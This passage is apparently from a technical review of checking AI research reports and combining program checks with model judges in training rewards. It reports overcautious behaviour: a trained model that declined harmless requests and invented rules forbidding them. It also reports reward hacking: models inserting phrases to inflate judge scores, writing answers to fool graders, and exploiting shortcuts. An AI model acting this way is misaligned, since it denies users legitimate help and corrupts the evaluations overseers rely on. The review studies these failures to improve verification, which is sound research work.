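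A multiverse can't detect a problem that all its analyses share. If the trial's nurses knew who was taking the drug and recorded lower readings for those patients, all 12 estimates would be too high.

### How well model judges handle the remainder

Language models are the usual substitute for experts on judgments that no program can make. Two benchmarks test how well this works, and their results seem to contradict each other.

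On RuVerBench, the best judge matched the human annotators on research reports. But the benchmark's criteria are specific, and Peng and colleagues removed any that depended on subjective preference. The benchmark therefore measures how well models apply a clear standard, and a judge may do much worse when people disagree about the standard itself. Even with clear criteria, some models did worse on those about reasoning. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic.

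Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges notice a flaw without being told what to look for. They took reports and working records from AI research agents and had a language model insert one flaw into a copy of each, such as a conclusion that the evidence does not support. Two annotators checked every pair. A judge then scored the original and the flawed copy separately, and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

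The best of 14 judges gave the flawed version a lower score for 45.7% of planted flaws in reasoning, 54.5% of those in tool use and 47.5% of those in final reports. The other flaws, about half, left the score unchanged or raised it. Ties count as failures, so a judge that always gave both versions the same score would get 0%, and a rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge does worse than tossing a coin.

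Judges did better when they scored each step or passage separately. With a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 24% to 55% on reasoning and from 33% to 57% on reports. Scoring the whole text worked better for problems that no single passage reveals, such as drifting off topic. Newer models may notice more.

The two benchmarks together suggest that a model judge is much more reliable when someone has already worked out what to ask. The question "Does the report explain why it excluded 31 patients, and does the explanation apply equally to both groups?" directs the judge to a possible flaw that it would have to find on its own if asked only "Is this a good analysis?" An expert can write such questions once for a type of report and reuse them, but the questions won't cover flaws the expert did not think of.

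Neither benchmark tests whether judges improve when they also see the results of program checks. The closest evidence comes from earlier sections, where Luo and colleagues' auditor became much more accurate when it could read the logs and code, as did Zhao and colleagues' model when it could run the tools. Those questions had factual answers that the extra evidence could settle. The benefit is probably smaller for a question such as whether an effect matters to patients. A list of passed checks could even mislead a judge into trusting the interpretation because the arithmetic is right. Researchers could test this by planting errors of interpretation in reports with correct numbers and having the same judge score them with and without the check results.

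### Reporting what remains open

The simplest way to report these claims is to keep the program's verdict separate from the model's opinion. Suppose the trial's investigators assigned patients at random and set no threshold for a worthwhile effect. The end of the audit might then look like this:

| Claim | Program | Model judge | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure fell by 6.2 mmHg | Pass | Not asked | None |
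| The exclusions do not bias the result | Fail on the narrower claim (5.3 mmHg with all patients) | The difference probably matters | Ask a statistician |
| The drug lowers blood pressure | No check exists | Likely, because of the random assignment | None, but label it as an opinion |
| The effect is clinically meaningful | No check exists | Abstains | Ask a cardiologist |

A judge can also attach a probability to a claim, but a figure such as "80% likely" is useful only if about 80% of the claims given that figure turn out to be right. Checking this to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 such claims, each with a trustworthy human verdict. The Kosmos study had 19 interpretations in total, too few for this check.

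A judge abstains when it declines to give a verdict. If the scoring counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the judge will do better by guessing. If abstaining is not penalized, the judge can reach high accuracy by answering only the easy questions. Reporting the abstention rate beside the accuracy exposes that strategy.

As in the cardiology study, disagreement between judges can show which claims to refer to an expert. Peng and colleagues compared three of the strongest models on research reports and found that their errors overlapped by only 16%. Suppose two judges each get 80 of 1,000 criteria wrong, and both are wrong on 16% of the criteria that at least one gets wrong. They then share about 22 errors and disagree on about 116 criteria. If an expert settles those 116 correctly, the error rate falls from 8% to about 2%.

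Asking the same judge again helps less. On RuVerBench, taking the majority of three to five answers from one model gave most of the possible improvement, because more votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. The calculation above also assumes that each criterion has a right answer. On a matter of judgment, two models may agree because their training gave them the same conventional view.

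Experts have limited time, and a typical Kosmos report has three or four sections with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims to check. If the mix is the same as in the study, only 14 to 19 of them are interpretations. Referring those to experts and leaving the rest to programs would save the experts most of the work, and it would be sensible to start with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong. Experts also disagree, so for an important judgment it is better to ask two and report both answers than to average them.

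### Should there be one overall score?

Many uses need a single number. Anyone choosing between two systems, or picking the best of a hundred reports, must eventually combine the verdicts, and a published formula for doing so is easier to criticise than a private impression. Training also needs a single reward, which often includes a judge's score. A long table of separate verdicts lets an author quote the favourable rows and leave out the others.

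But a single overall score can change without any change in quality, because it depends on the mix of statements. In the Kosmos study, about 84% of the statements about data and literature held up, compared with 58% of the interpretations. The overall figure was 79%. At those rates, it would have been 71% if half of the statements had been interpretations, and 83% if only one in twenty had been. A system could therefore raise its score by adding routine calculations and interpreting less, even if readers wanted the interpretations most.

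A single score doesn't show how much of it depends on a judge's opinion. Suppose two reports both score 80 out of 100. In one, programs confirmed claims worth 80 points and found errors in the rest. In the other, programs confirmed claims worth 30 points, and a model judge awarded the other 50 for interpretations it found convincing. A different judge could change the second score a lot but would hardly change the first.

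When a person will read the audit, it is better to report results separately for each type of claim, along with the coverage and the number of abstentions. If a decision requires a single score, the separate results should still accompany it, and whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing any reports. Choosing the weights requires a judgment about how much a sound interpretation is worth compared with a correct calculation, which no program can settle.

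## Combining program checks and model judgment in one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, so developers who have both program checks and a model judge must combine their results into a hybrid reward. The formula for combining them matters most when the check and the judge disagree.

Suppose a model writes two answers to the same question. Answer A fails the check and pleases the judge, so its check score c is 0 and its judge score j is 1.0. Answer B passes the check but reads badly, so c is 1 and j is 0.2. Three simple formulas treat them differently:

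| Rule | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0.5c + 0.5j | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Nine parts judge to one part check | 0.1c + 0.9j | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Multiplication | c × j | 0 | 0.20 |

Most of the systems in this section train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO, like rbio1's training, rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same question. If the group contains only A and B, the higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, however close their scores are. The equal mix therefore pushes the model towards B as hard as multiplication does, and the nine-to-one mix pushes it equally hard towards A.

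In a weighted mix where the check has weight w and the judge scores the failing answer higher by g, the passing answer wins when w > g/(1 + g). For A and B, g is 0.8, so B wins when w is above 0.44. When w is above 0.5, a passing answer always beats a failing one.

Mixing the scores from a program check and a model judge works when they measure separate merits and strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, a program might test whether every chart in a report has labelled axes while a judge rates the explanation. A nine-to-one mix in the judge's favor makes sense if the check covers little of the task or often rejects good answers, but not if a failed check means that the report's main figure is wrong.

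Multiplying the model judge's score by the result of a pass/fail check turns the check into a gate, so an answer that fails it scores zero. This is appropriate when a failure makes the rest of the answer worthless and the check seldom rejects correct work. False rejections accumulate over several gates. If a report has to pass ten checks and each one independently rejects 5% of correct claims, about 40% of correct reports score zero. The model also learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, because every reward is then 0.

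All three formulas assume that the check returned a pass or a fail. An inconclusive check gives no value for c, and the designs below handle this in different ways.

### Choosing a check or a judge

Developers can avoid the conflict by never using both on the same task. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, trained one model on four kinds of task with the rule

reward = c for tasks that a program can check, j for all others

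Programs scored the maths and coding tasks, and a judge scored creative writing by comparing pairs of texts. For general knowledge questions, the researchers put the correct answer and 15 wrong ones into the prompt and asked the model to reason and write out its choice, so that a program could score the answer by matching text. Because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt, the program's scores are never compared with the judge's.

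The best version of the model scored 6.2% higher than one trained on all four tasks at once. That gain came from the order of training (code, maths, questions, then writing), and both versions used the same kinds of reward, so it isn't evidence for the hybrid reward. The rule also fits semi-verifiable tasks badly, because the whole bicycle-lane report would have to go either to a program that ignores the argument or to a judge that doesn't count the injuries again.

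*SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, chooses for each answer instead of each task. It trains a 27-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. A program first compares the answer with a reference by exact match, numerical agreement or a comparison of sets. If the program confirms the answer, the outcome score is 1. Otherwise a judge compares the answer with the reference and returns a score between 0 and 1. The full reward is

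reward = outcome + λ₁ × format + λ₂ × turns

The format score is 1 if every tool call is well formed. The turns score is highest when the agent uses between 20% and 70% of its allowed turns, and negative for very short searches and those that use more than 80%.

This design handles inconclusive checks well. An answer that gives a person's name in another language doesn't match the reference text, but the judge can still accept it. However, the program can only confirm answers, not reject them, so if the judge mistakenly thinks that answer A matches the reference, A gets 1.0, the same as B. A program could safely reject some answers itself, such as a plain 5.2 when the reference is 6.2.

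Training raised the model's score from 61.0 to 70.06 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and from 44.70 to 52.55 on a benchmark of research reports. The process also included new training questions and a round of supervised training on successful searches, so the reward's share of these gains is unknown.

### A fixed mix

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team, uses the nine-to-one mix. Its model imitates the software environments that AI agents work in, so after an agent types a command, the model predicts what the terminal will print. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average rating is multiplied by 5 to give a score between 5 and 25. Some training examples also come with a program that tests the prediction and returns 0 or 25. The combination is

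reward = 0.9 × judge's score + 0.1 × program's score

Passing the program's test is therefore worth 2.5 points, about as much as half a point on the judge's average rating. For example, a prediction that fails the test but has an average rating of 4 scores 18 points, while one that passes with an average rating of 3 scores 16.

The Qwen team included the program partly because the model had learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. These phrases don't affect the program's score, but the program contributes only a tenth of the reward, so it can only partly offset the judge's inflated scores. The team also removed the model's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge, and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output was fixed.

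Training with this reward was stable. Two alternatives that relied on a judge alone did worse. In one, the judge picked which of two predictions was closer to the real output, and the model learned slowly. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and the model barely learned. Both alternatives also replaced the five ratings with a single question, so the comparison doesn't show how much the program contributed.

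### A judge that sees the check's results

Instead of adding two scores, a developer can give the check's results to the judge and let the judge decide:

reward = judge(answer, results of the check)

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined program checks with model judgment in a system called Agent World Model. A language model wrote 1,000 small applications, such as shops and booking services, each with its own database and tasks for an agent. It also wrote a program for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's work and reports what changed. GPT-5 reads this report and the record of the agent's actions. The agent earns 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A badly formed tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

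They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on part of this collection and compared the combined reward with its two components. The table gives success rates in per cent on BFCLv3, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Reward | BFCLv3, 4B | 8B | 14B | τ²-bench, 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 15.8 | 26.4 | 36.7 |
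| Judge only | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| Code only | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Judge with the code's results | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 22.6 | 33.5 | 39.0 |

The combined reward scored best in every column. On τ²-bench, training with only the judge or only the code made the largest model worse than it was before training. On a third benchmark, the combined reward matched or slightly beat the judge alone.

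The advantage over code alone may be smaller where the checks are better. Two language models examined 100 of the applications and reported bugs in 74% and 83% of them. A rigid check will wrongly fail an agent that runs into a bug. The code-only reward also gave no credit for partly completed tasks.

The judge has a separate label for attempts that failed because of the application. This report would call those attempts inconclusive, but they receive a reward of 0, the same as failures caused by the agent's own mistakes. They made up about 4% of attempts.

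Wang and colleagues also tested how stable such verdicts are by having GPT-5.1 judge 100 attempts five times each. For 90.8% of the attempts, it gave the same answer all five times on whether the task was completed. This does not show that the verdicts were correct, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

### A learned score within fixed limits

A program's verdict can also limit the range of a model's score. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a maths checker with a reward model, a neural network that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one is better and gives each answer a score.

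They first tested the checkers and the reward model on 750 answers to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones, and another rejected 90%. At its most lenient setting, the reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. Simply blending the two signals tended to make training unstable.

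Their formula is

- fail: reward = −α + 2αs
- pass: reward = (1 − β) + 2βs

where s is the reward model's score, rescaled separately for the failing and the passing answers in a group so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1. With α and β both at 0.05, failing answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Answer A, as the only failing answer, would get −0.05, and B would get 0.95. A failing answer can never overtake a passing one as long as α + β is less than 1.

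Within each group, the reward model now only ranks answers that received the same verdict. This helps most when all the answers fail, since the checker alone would then give no training signal. But in that case, the limits on the reward model's scores stop working if training divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Scores between −0.05 and 0.05 then have the same effect as scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and the reward model alone determines the training signal.

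Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems at a time and tested it on four sets of easily checked problems and two sets of harder ones, which a language model graded. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Easy tests: reward model | Checker | Both | Hard tests: reward model | Checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
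| Hard to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

Before this training, the model scored 48.2 on the easy tests and 47.1 on the hard ones. After training with only the checker and hard-to-check problems, it scored slightly lower on the easy tests, probably because the checker rejected so many correct answers.

Ranking the failing answers helped more than ranking the passing ones, which makes sense if some of the failing answers were correct. A reward model with about ten times as many parameters made no clear difference. The full method also gives more weight to questions where the reward model's scores vary widely, which accounts for 1.2 points of the gain on the easy tests.

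### RLR3: a route for each criterion

The designs so far produce one check verdict for the whole answer. RLR3, a system by Yu and colleagues, instead combines verdicts on individual grading criteria, some from programs and others from a judge. Its tasks are questions about images, such as charts, documents and geometry diagrams.

Several strong models write a rubric for each question, with about three criteria on average. Each criterion has a weight and is labeled essential or additional. If a program can check the criterion, it also names one of a few verifiers, which compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists or positions in an image. About 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data could be checked by a program.

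Suppose a question shows a bar chart of monthly sales and asks which month was highest and how far it was above the average. The rubric might be:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month is March | Essential | 0.4 | Text verifier |
| The difference is 40 units | Essential | 0.4 | Expression verifier |
| The answer explains how to read the chart | Additional | 0.2 | Judge |

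For the first two criteria, a language model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The model receives the question, the answer and the criterion, but not the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the answer. For the third criterion, the same model scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1. It receives a reference text but not the image, because with the image it might work out the solution itself and give credit for something the answer never stated.

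The reward is

reward = gate × Σ wₖsₖ

where wₖ and sₖ are the weight and score of criterion k. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly met, and 1 otherwise. An answer with the right month, the right difference and no explanation earns 0.8. One with the right month, the wrong difference and an excellent explanation would earn 0.6 from the sum, but the gate reduces it to 0. Answers that repeat themselves endlessly, mix languages or exceed the length limit also earn 0.

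RLR3 spreads out scores that are close together before adding them up. If two transcriptions of a document match the original by 99% and 90%, and both are above the passing threshold, their scores become 1 and 0.5, so the difference between them counts for more. But if an answer's scores drop to 0.5 this way on two essential criteria, it counts as partly meeting both, and the gate gives it 0. So whether an answer passes the gate can depend on the other answers in its group.

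Yu and colleagues trained the image-reading model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with RLR3 and with ordinary program checks of the final answer, on three collections of training questions. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks, and the model scored 73.5 before training.

| Training questions | Program checks only | RLR3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
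| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

RLR3 did better in 31 of the 45 individual comparisons and worse in 12. The largest gain was 7.0 points and the largest loss 3.6. The average gains are small, and some of the difference may be luck in choosing which version to report. The researchers saved each model ten times during training and reported the version with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks.

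The grading model also needed training, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%, measured against the combined verdicts of several stronger models. It judged every criterion correctly for 87.3% of answers.

To measure false accepts, they wrote 1,000 bad answers of four kinds and graded them with the full system and with three weakened versions. The table shows the percentage of undeserved credit.

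| Version | No final answer | Off topic | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Grader sees the image | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Grader sees the image and the correct values | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program verifier | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

All four versions had almost the same accuracy on ordinary answers, between 94.6% and 95.3%. A developer who tested the grader only on ordinary answers would have concluded that the program verifier and the hidden values made no difference.

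The full system gave undeserved credit to plausible wrong answers on 3.2% of the criteria with a program verifier and 8.7% of the judged ones. With answers written to fool the grader, the program route did worse, at 21.4% against 13.7%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two routes handle different criteria. But the program route still relies on a language model to extract the value, and if an answer mentions several candidates without choosing one, the extractor may pick the right one.

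### Data analyses and research reports

Most of these results come from maths, images and the use of software tools. Among the systems above, only *SearchArt* trains an agent to write research reports. A related system trains the judge itself. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, taught a small model to search for evidence before choosing the better of two long answers about general knowledge, science or medicine. Its training reward is

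reward = v + λt if the choice is right, and 0 otherwise

where v is 1 for a right choice and t is the credit for using suitable tools. Searching well for evidence earns nothing if the verdict is wrong.

The trained judge chose the better of two scientific answers 90% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o without tools and 59% with them. A fairer comparison is a judge of the same size trained on the same data without tools, which reached 73%. But the test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs. A language model wrote the better answer using a source document and the worse answer without one, so the judge may have learned to recognise answers written from a document. On two general benchmarks, where the pairs came from elsewhere, its average accuracy was 78.5%, about the same as a rival's 78.1%.

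Agent World Model's result probably transfers best to data analysis. Comparing a database before and after an agent's work is similar to comparing row counts and totals before and after a join. Luo and colleagues' auditor also improved when it could see logs and code. But the tasks in Agent World Model ask for definite changes, whereas an analysis of the wrong group of customers can leave evidence that looks normal.

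The limits in *Hybrid Reinforcement* depend on a checker that almost never accepts a wrong answer. If the check just reruns the author's own code, the delivery report passes despite its wrong mean, and the formula always gives it a higher reward than any report that fails. Fixed limits work much better when the check compares the result with an independent reference.

RLR3's routing fits reports because a report consists of separate claims. But a rubric for a long report may have dozens of criteria instead of three, which would make false rejects at the gate far more common. It would be safer to make only a few criteria essential, such as the main estimate.

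Checking also takes much longer. Agent World Model scores up to 1,024 attempts in each training step. Zhao and colleagues timed tool calls at 283 seconds each. If every attempt needed one call that slow, a step with 1,024 attempts would take about 80 hours of tool time, though many calls could run at once.

For the drug trial report, a reasonable starting point would be to gate the reward on whether the 6.2 mmHg estimate matches an independent re-analysis, and to have a judge assess the causal and clinical claims after it is given the results of all the checks. Inconclusive checks would count toward neither the sum nor the total weight, unless the author caused the problem. Developers could test this design as Wang and colleagues tested theirs, by training on the same set of analyses with the judge alone, the checks alone and both together.

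## Training and selecting against imperfect checks

Developers usually measure a check's error rates on ordinary outputs, but selection and training then favour the outputs that pass. Suppose a check accepts 1% of wrong answers, and a model attempts a problem it can't solve, so all its answers are wrong. If the model writes 100 independent answers and a program keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the check's error rate is still 1%.

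Unlike selection, training makes accepted answers more common in the next batch. Reward hacking occurs when a model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

### Picking the best of N

The effect of selection is easy to calculate in one simple case. Let S be the check's score and Q the true quality of an output, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

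Q = rS + √(1 − r²) × e

where e is the part of quality that the score doesn't reflect. It averages zero and is independent of S. Picking the output with the highest score uses only the scores, so it favours neither high nor low values of e. On average, the chosen output therefore has quality

r × (the expected highest score among N outputs)

If a check's scores have correlation r with true quality, picking the highest-scoring output yields r times the gain a perfect check would. With 100 outputs, the highest score is expected to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so with r = 0.5 the chosen output's expected quality is about 1.25 standard deviations above average. With 4,096 outputs, the figures are about 3.6 and 1.8. Quality still rises with more candidates, but the score overstates it by a growing amount.

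*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proved this result and simulated it with 20,000 trials per setting. At r = 0.5 and N = 4,096, the imperfect check achieved 50.2% of the perfect check's gain. The simulation made the same assumptions as the proof, including normal distributions and independent outputs, so it confirms the algebra but does not show that real checks behave this way.

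In their preregistered tests, the formula failed in both directions. One test used about 10 billion small programs, whose true quality a computer could measure by running them. A learned check that used only surface features had a correlation of about 0.50 with quality, and at N = 4,096 its picks were worth 32% as much as a perfect check's. But when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged real code without running it, the correlation was only about 0.12, and its picks at N = 32 were worth 74% as much. These percentages compare total value instead of the gain over an average candidate, so when most candidates are already good, they overstate how much a check helps.

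An overall correlation can misstate how well a check ranks the best candidates, which is what matters for selection. When Reddy M and Karmakar used the agreement between rankings instead, their median prediction error for the model judges fell to 4%. Selecting from more candidates can also make results worse, which cannot happen under the normal model. In a smaller set of programs, the quality of the learned check's picks peaked at about 512 candidates. By 2,048 it had fallen to 0.10, versus 0.08 for a random pick, while a check that ran the programs reached 0.83.

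### Training with a leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how naturally occurring false accepts affect training. Zhang used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Two groups of training runs used the same small model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B), 250 problems, five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO. One group rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang then scored both groups on 292 unseen problems with extra tests.

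The group trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On the unseen problems, it finished 0.20 points behind (90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind). Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap below 1.5 points as no meaningful harm, and the result met that standard. But training added only about 2 to 3 points on the unseen MBPP problems in either group, so 1.5 points is a generous margin. The models and the training runs were also small.

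Part of the extra reward went to programs that were wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and classed 47.57% as genuinely wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

These false accepts made up about 15% of the rewarded programs at both the start and the end of training, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The 55 programs in the largest group of genuinely wrong ones were all different, so there was no single trick for the model to repeat. Results were similar for two other small models.

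### Random and systematic errors

A check with random errors still rewards right answers more than wrong ones on average. If it reverses 15% of its verdicts at random, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.15. Plesner and colleagues found that training tolerated random errors of up to 15% with little loss.

Systematic errors don't average out. If a check always accepts wrong answers with a certain feature, those answers get the same reward of 1 as right ones. If they are also easier to produce, training can lead the model to produce them. The check may still have a very low overall error rate, because the feature is rare in ordinary answers.

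*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which systematic errors slowed training, stopped it early or made performance collapse, depending on the type of error. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude in their survey that false accepts that a model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly cause delay. They add that random errors can lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

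Zhang's false accepts were systematic, since the same wrong program passed the same tests every time. But they did little measurable harm, probably because each was specific to one problem. A trick that works on every problem is much more dangerous, and model judges are vulnerable to such tricks because the same biases affect all their scores.

### Training against model judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, treated one strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used these judges to train other models. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the strong model on ordinary outputs (100 is perfect agreement) and how the strong model's scores for the trained models changed during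 training.

| Judge | Agreement | Strong model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the strong model's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the strong model | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the strong model | 89.3 | Kept rising |

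A judge's agreement with the strong model on ordinary outputs didn't predict whether training against that judge would succeed. The 14B judge with rubrics had higher agreement than either successful judge, but training against it failed. Larger judges that didn't reason only delayed the decline.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the reasoning judges were not the solution they had appeared to be. One of the trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to decline harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them and add a favourable assessment of its own reply. It did this consistently in the roughly 100 examples they inspected. The strong model scored these replies highly, even after several rewrites of its instructions to target the pattern.

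The trick also worked on a judge not used in the training. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The reasoning judges therefore helped by the researchers' standard, but that standard was open to the same exploit.

### Reward hacking with rubrics

Rubrics make a judge's task more specific, but models can still exploit the judge's errors or gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and used three frontier models as a reference panel.

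At regular intervals during training, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In these cases, the judges typically credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated or just touched on the right topic.

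The strong judge didn't solve the second problem. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had dropped by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The pass rate on these criteria rose by 14.9 percentage points, while the pass rate on criteria about avoiding errors and other faults fell by 2.0 points. This is consistent with the model learning to add material, but the evidence is correlational. Two other limitations are that the reference panel consists of models and that each setting had only one training run.

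A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence that a judge's bias causes such losses. In CHERRL, a test environment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a judge:

reward = judge's score + 0.5 if the answer has the favoured feature

The features were certain words, a certain layout, warm wishes and self-praise. Reward hacking appeared in six of eight combinations of feature and training data. It began between steps 68 and 478, and started earlier when the feature was common in good answers. In the other two combinations, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover.

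On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge. After training with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 36.1, below its starting score. The bonus for certain words did less damage, with a score of 44.4.

### When programs check only some criteria

In a semi-verifiable task, a model could put its effort into the checked criteria and neglect the rest, or it could raise its scores on the judged criteria without doing better on them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) gives a formal argument for expecting neglect. It builds on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. If a model divides a fixed amount of effort, it puts less into unmeasured qualities than the true goal requires. However,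 training isn't necessarily like dividing a fixed amount of effort, since getting better at one skill can improve another.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests that inflation may follow. Suppose half the reward for the bicycle-lane report comes from a program that checks the injury counts and half from a judge that scores the argument. Early in training, some reports have wrong counts, so the program affects which reports training favours. Once every report in a group has the right counts, the program adds the same amount to each reward, and that amount cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The judge's scores alone, with any bias they contain, then determine what the model learns.

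Both effects have some support. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, conciseness and factual accuracy fell, which looks like neglect of qualities that the rubric barely covered. The share of undeserved credit also grew under their weak judge, which is inflation of judged criteria. Program checks are vulnerable too, as Yu and colleagues found with answers written to fool RLR3's grader.

But both rubric experiments used a model to judge every criterion, so neither measured how effort shifts between criteria checked by a program and the rest. A direct test would be to train the same model several times, varying the share of criteria checked by a program, and then have experts grade the results on every criterion.

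### Held-out checks

A held-out check plays no part in training or selection. It works well when a shortcut raises the training score but not the held-out score. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents prediction tasks on synthetic tables. Each task had a shortcut that raised the score on the public test data, and the researchers removed it from a hidden test set.

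Model judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. In those runs, the median increase in prediction error on the hidden data was 1.005, compared with 0.012 in the other runs. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. Telling agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

In a real dataset, nobody removes the shortcut in advance. Suppose a shop wants to predict how much new customers will spend, and its sales table has several rows per customer. A random split puts the same customers in the training and held-out data, so a model that memorizes each customer's usual spending does well on both. The held-out data must contain only customers who don't appear in the training data.

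A second model judge is a weaker safeguard, as the Llama model's success with GPT-4.1 shows. A held-out check is better if it works differently from the training check, for example by re-analysing the data. Developers also need to use it sparingly, because if they try 50 versions of a model and keep the one with the best held-out score, they are selecting against that check too.

A gain on held-out data can also come from extra attempts. Tu and colleagues found that several published gains from verifiable rewards shrank substantially or disappeared when both sides of the comparison used the same number of attempts, the same prompts and the same version of the test data.

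### Audits and refreshed checks

An audit of accepted outputs looks for errors where they affect the result. If 5% of accepted outputs use some exploit, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The sample needs to come from recent outputs, because an exploit may appear only late in training.

Labelling the outputs that a check selects can also improve the check more than labelling random ones. In one preregistered test, Reddy M and Karmakar ran programs to find their true quality and retrained a learned check on the results. Labels for 300 programs that the check had selected improved it more than labels for 3,000 random ones. The advantage disappeared on real code, where the check was so weak that its selections were uninformative.

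Zhang's lower-compute audit is done before training. It samples 16 answers to each problem from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. These counts predicted well where false accepts would occur during training (a rank correlation of 0.80), but the audit can't find exploits that the model learns later.

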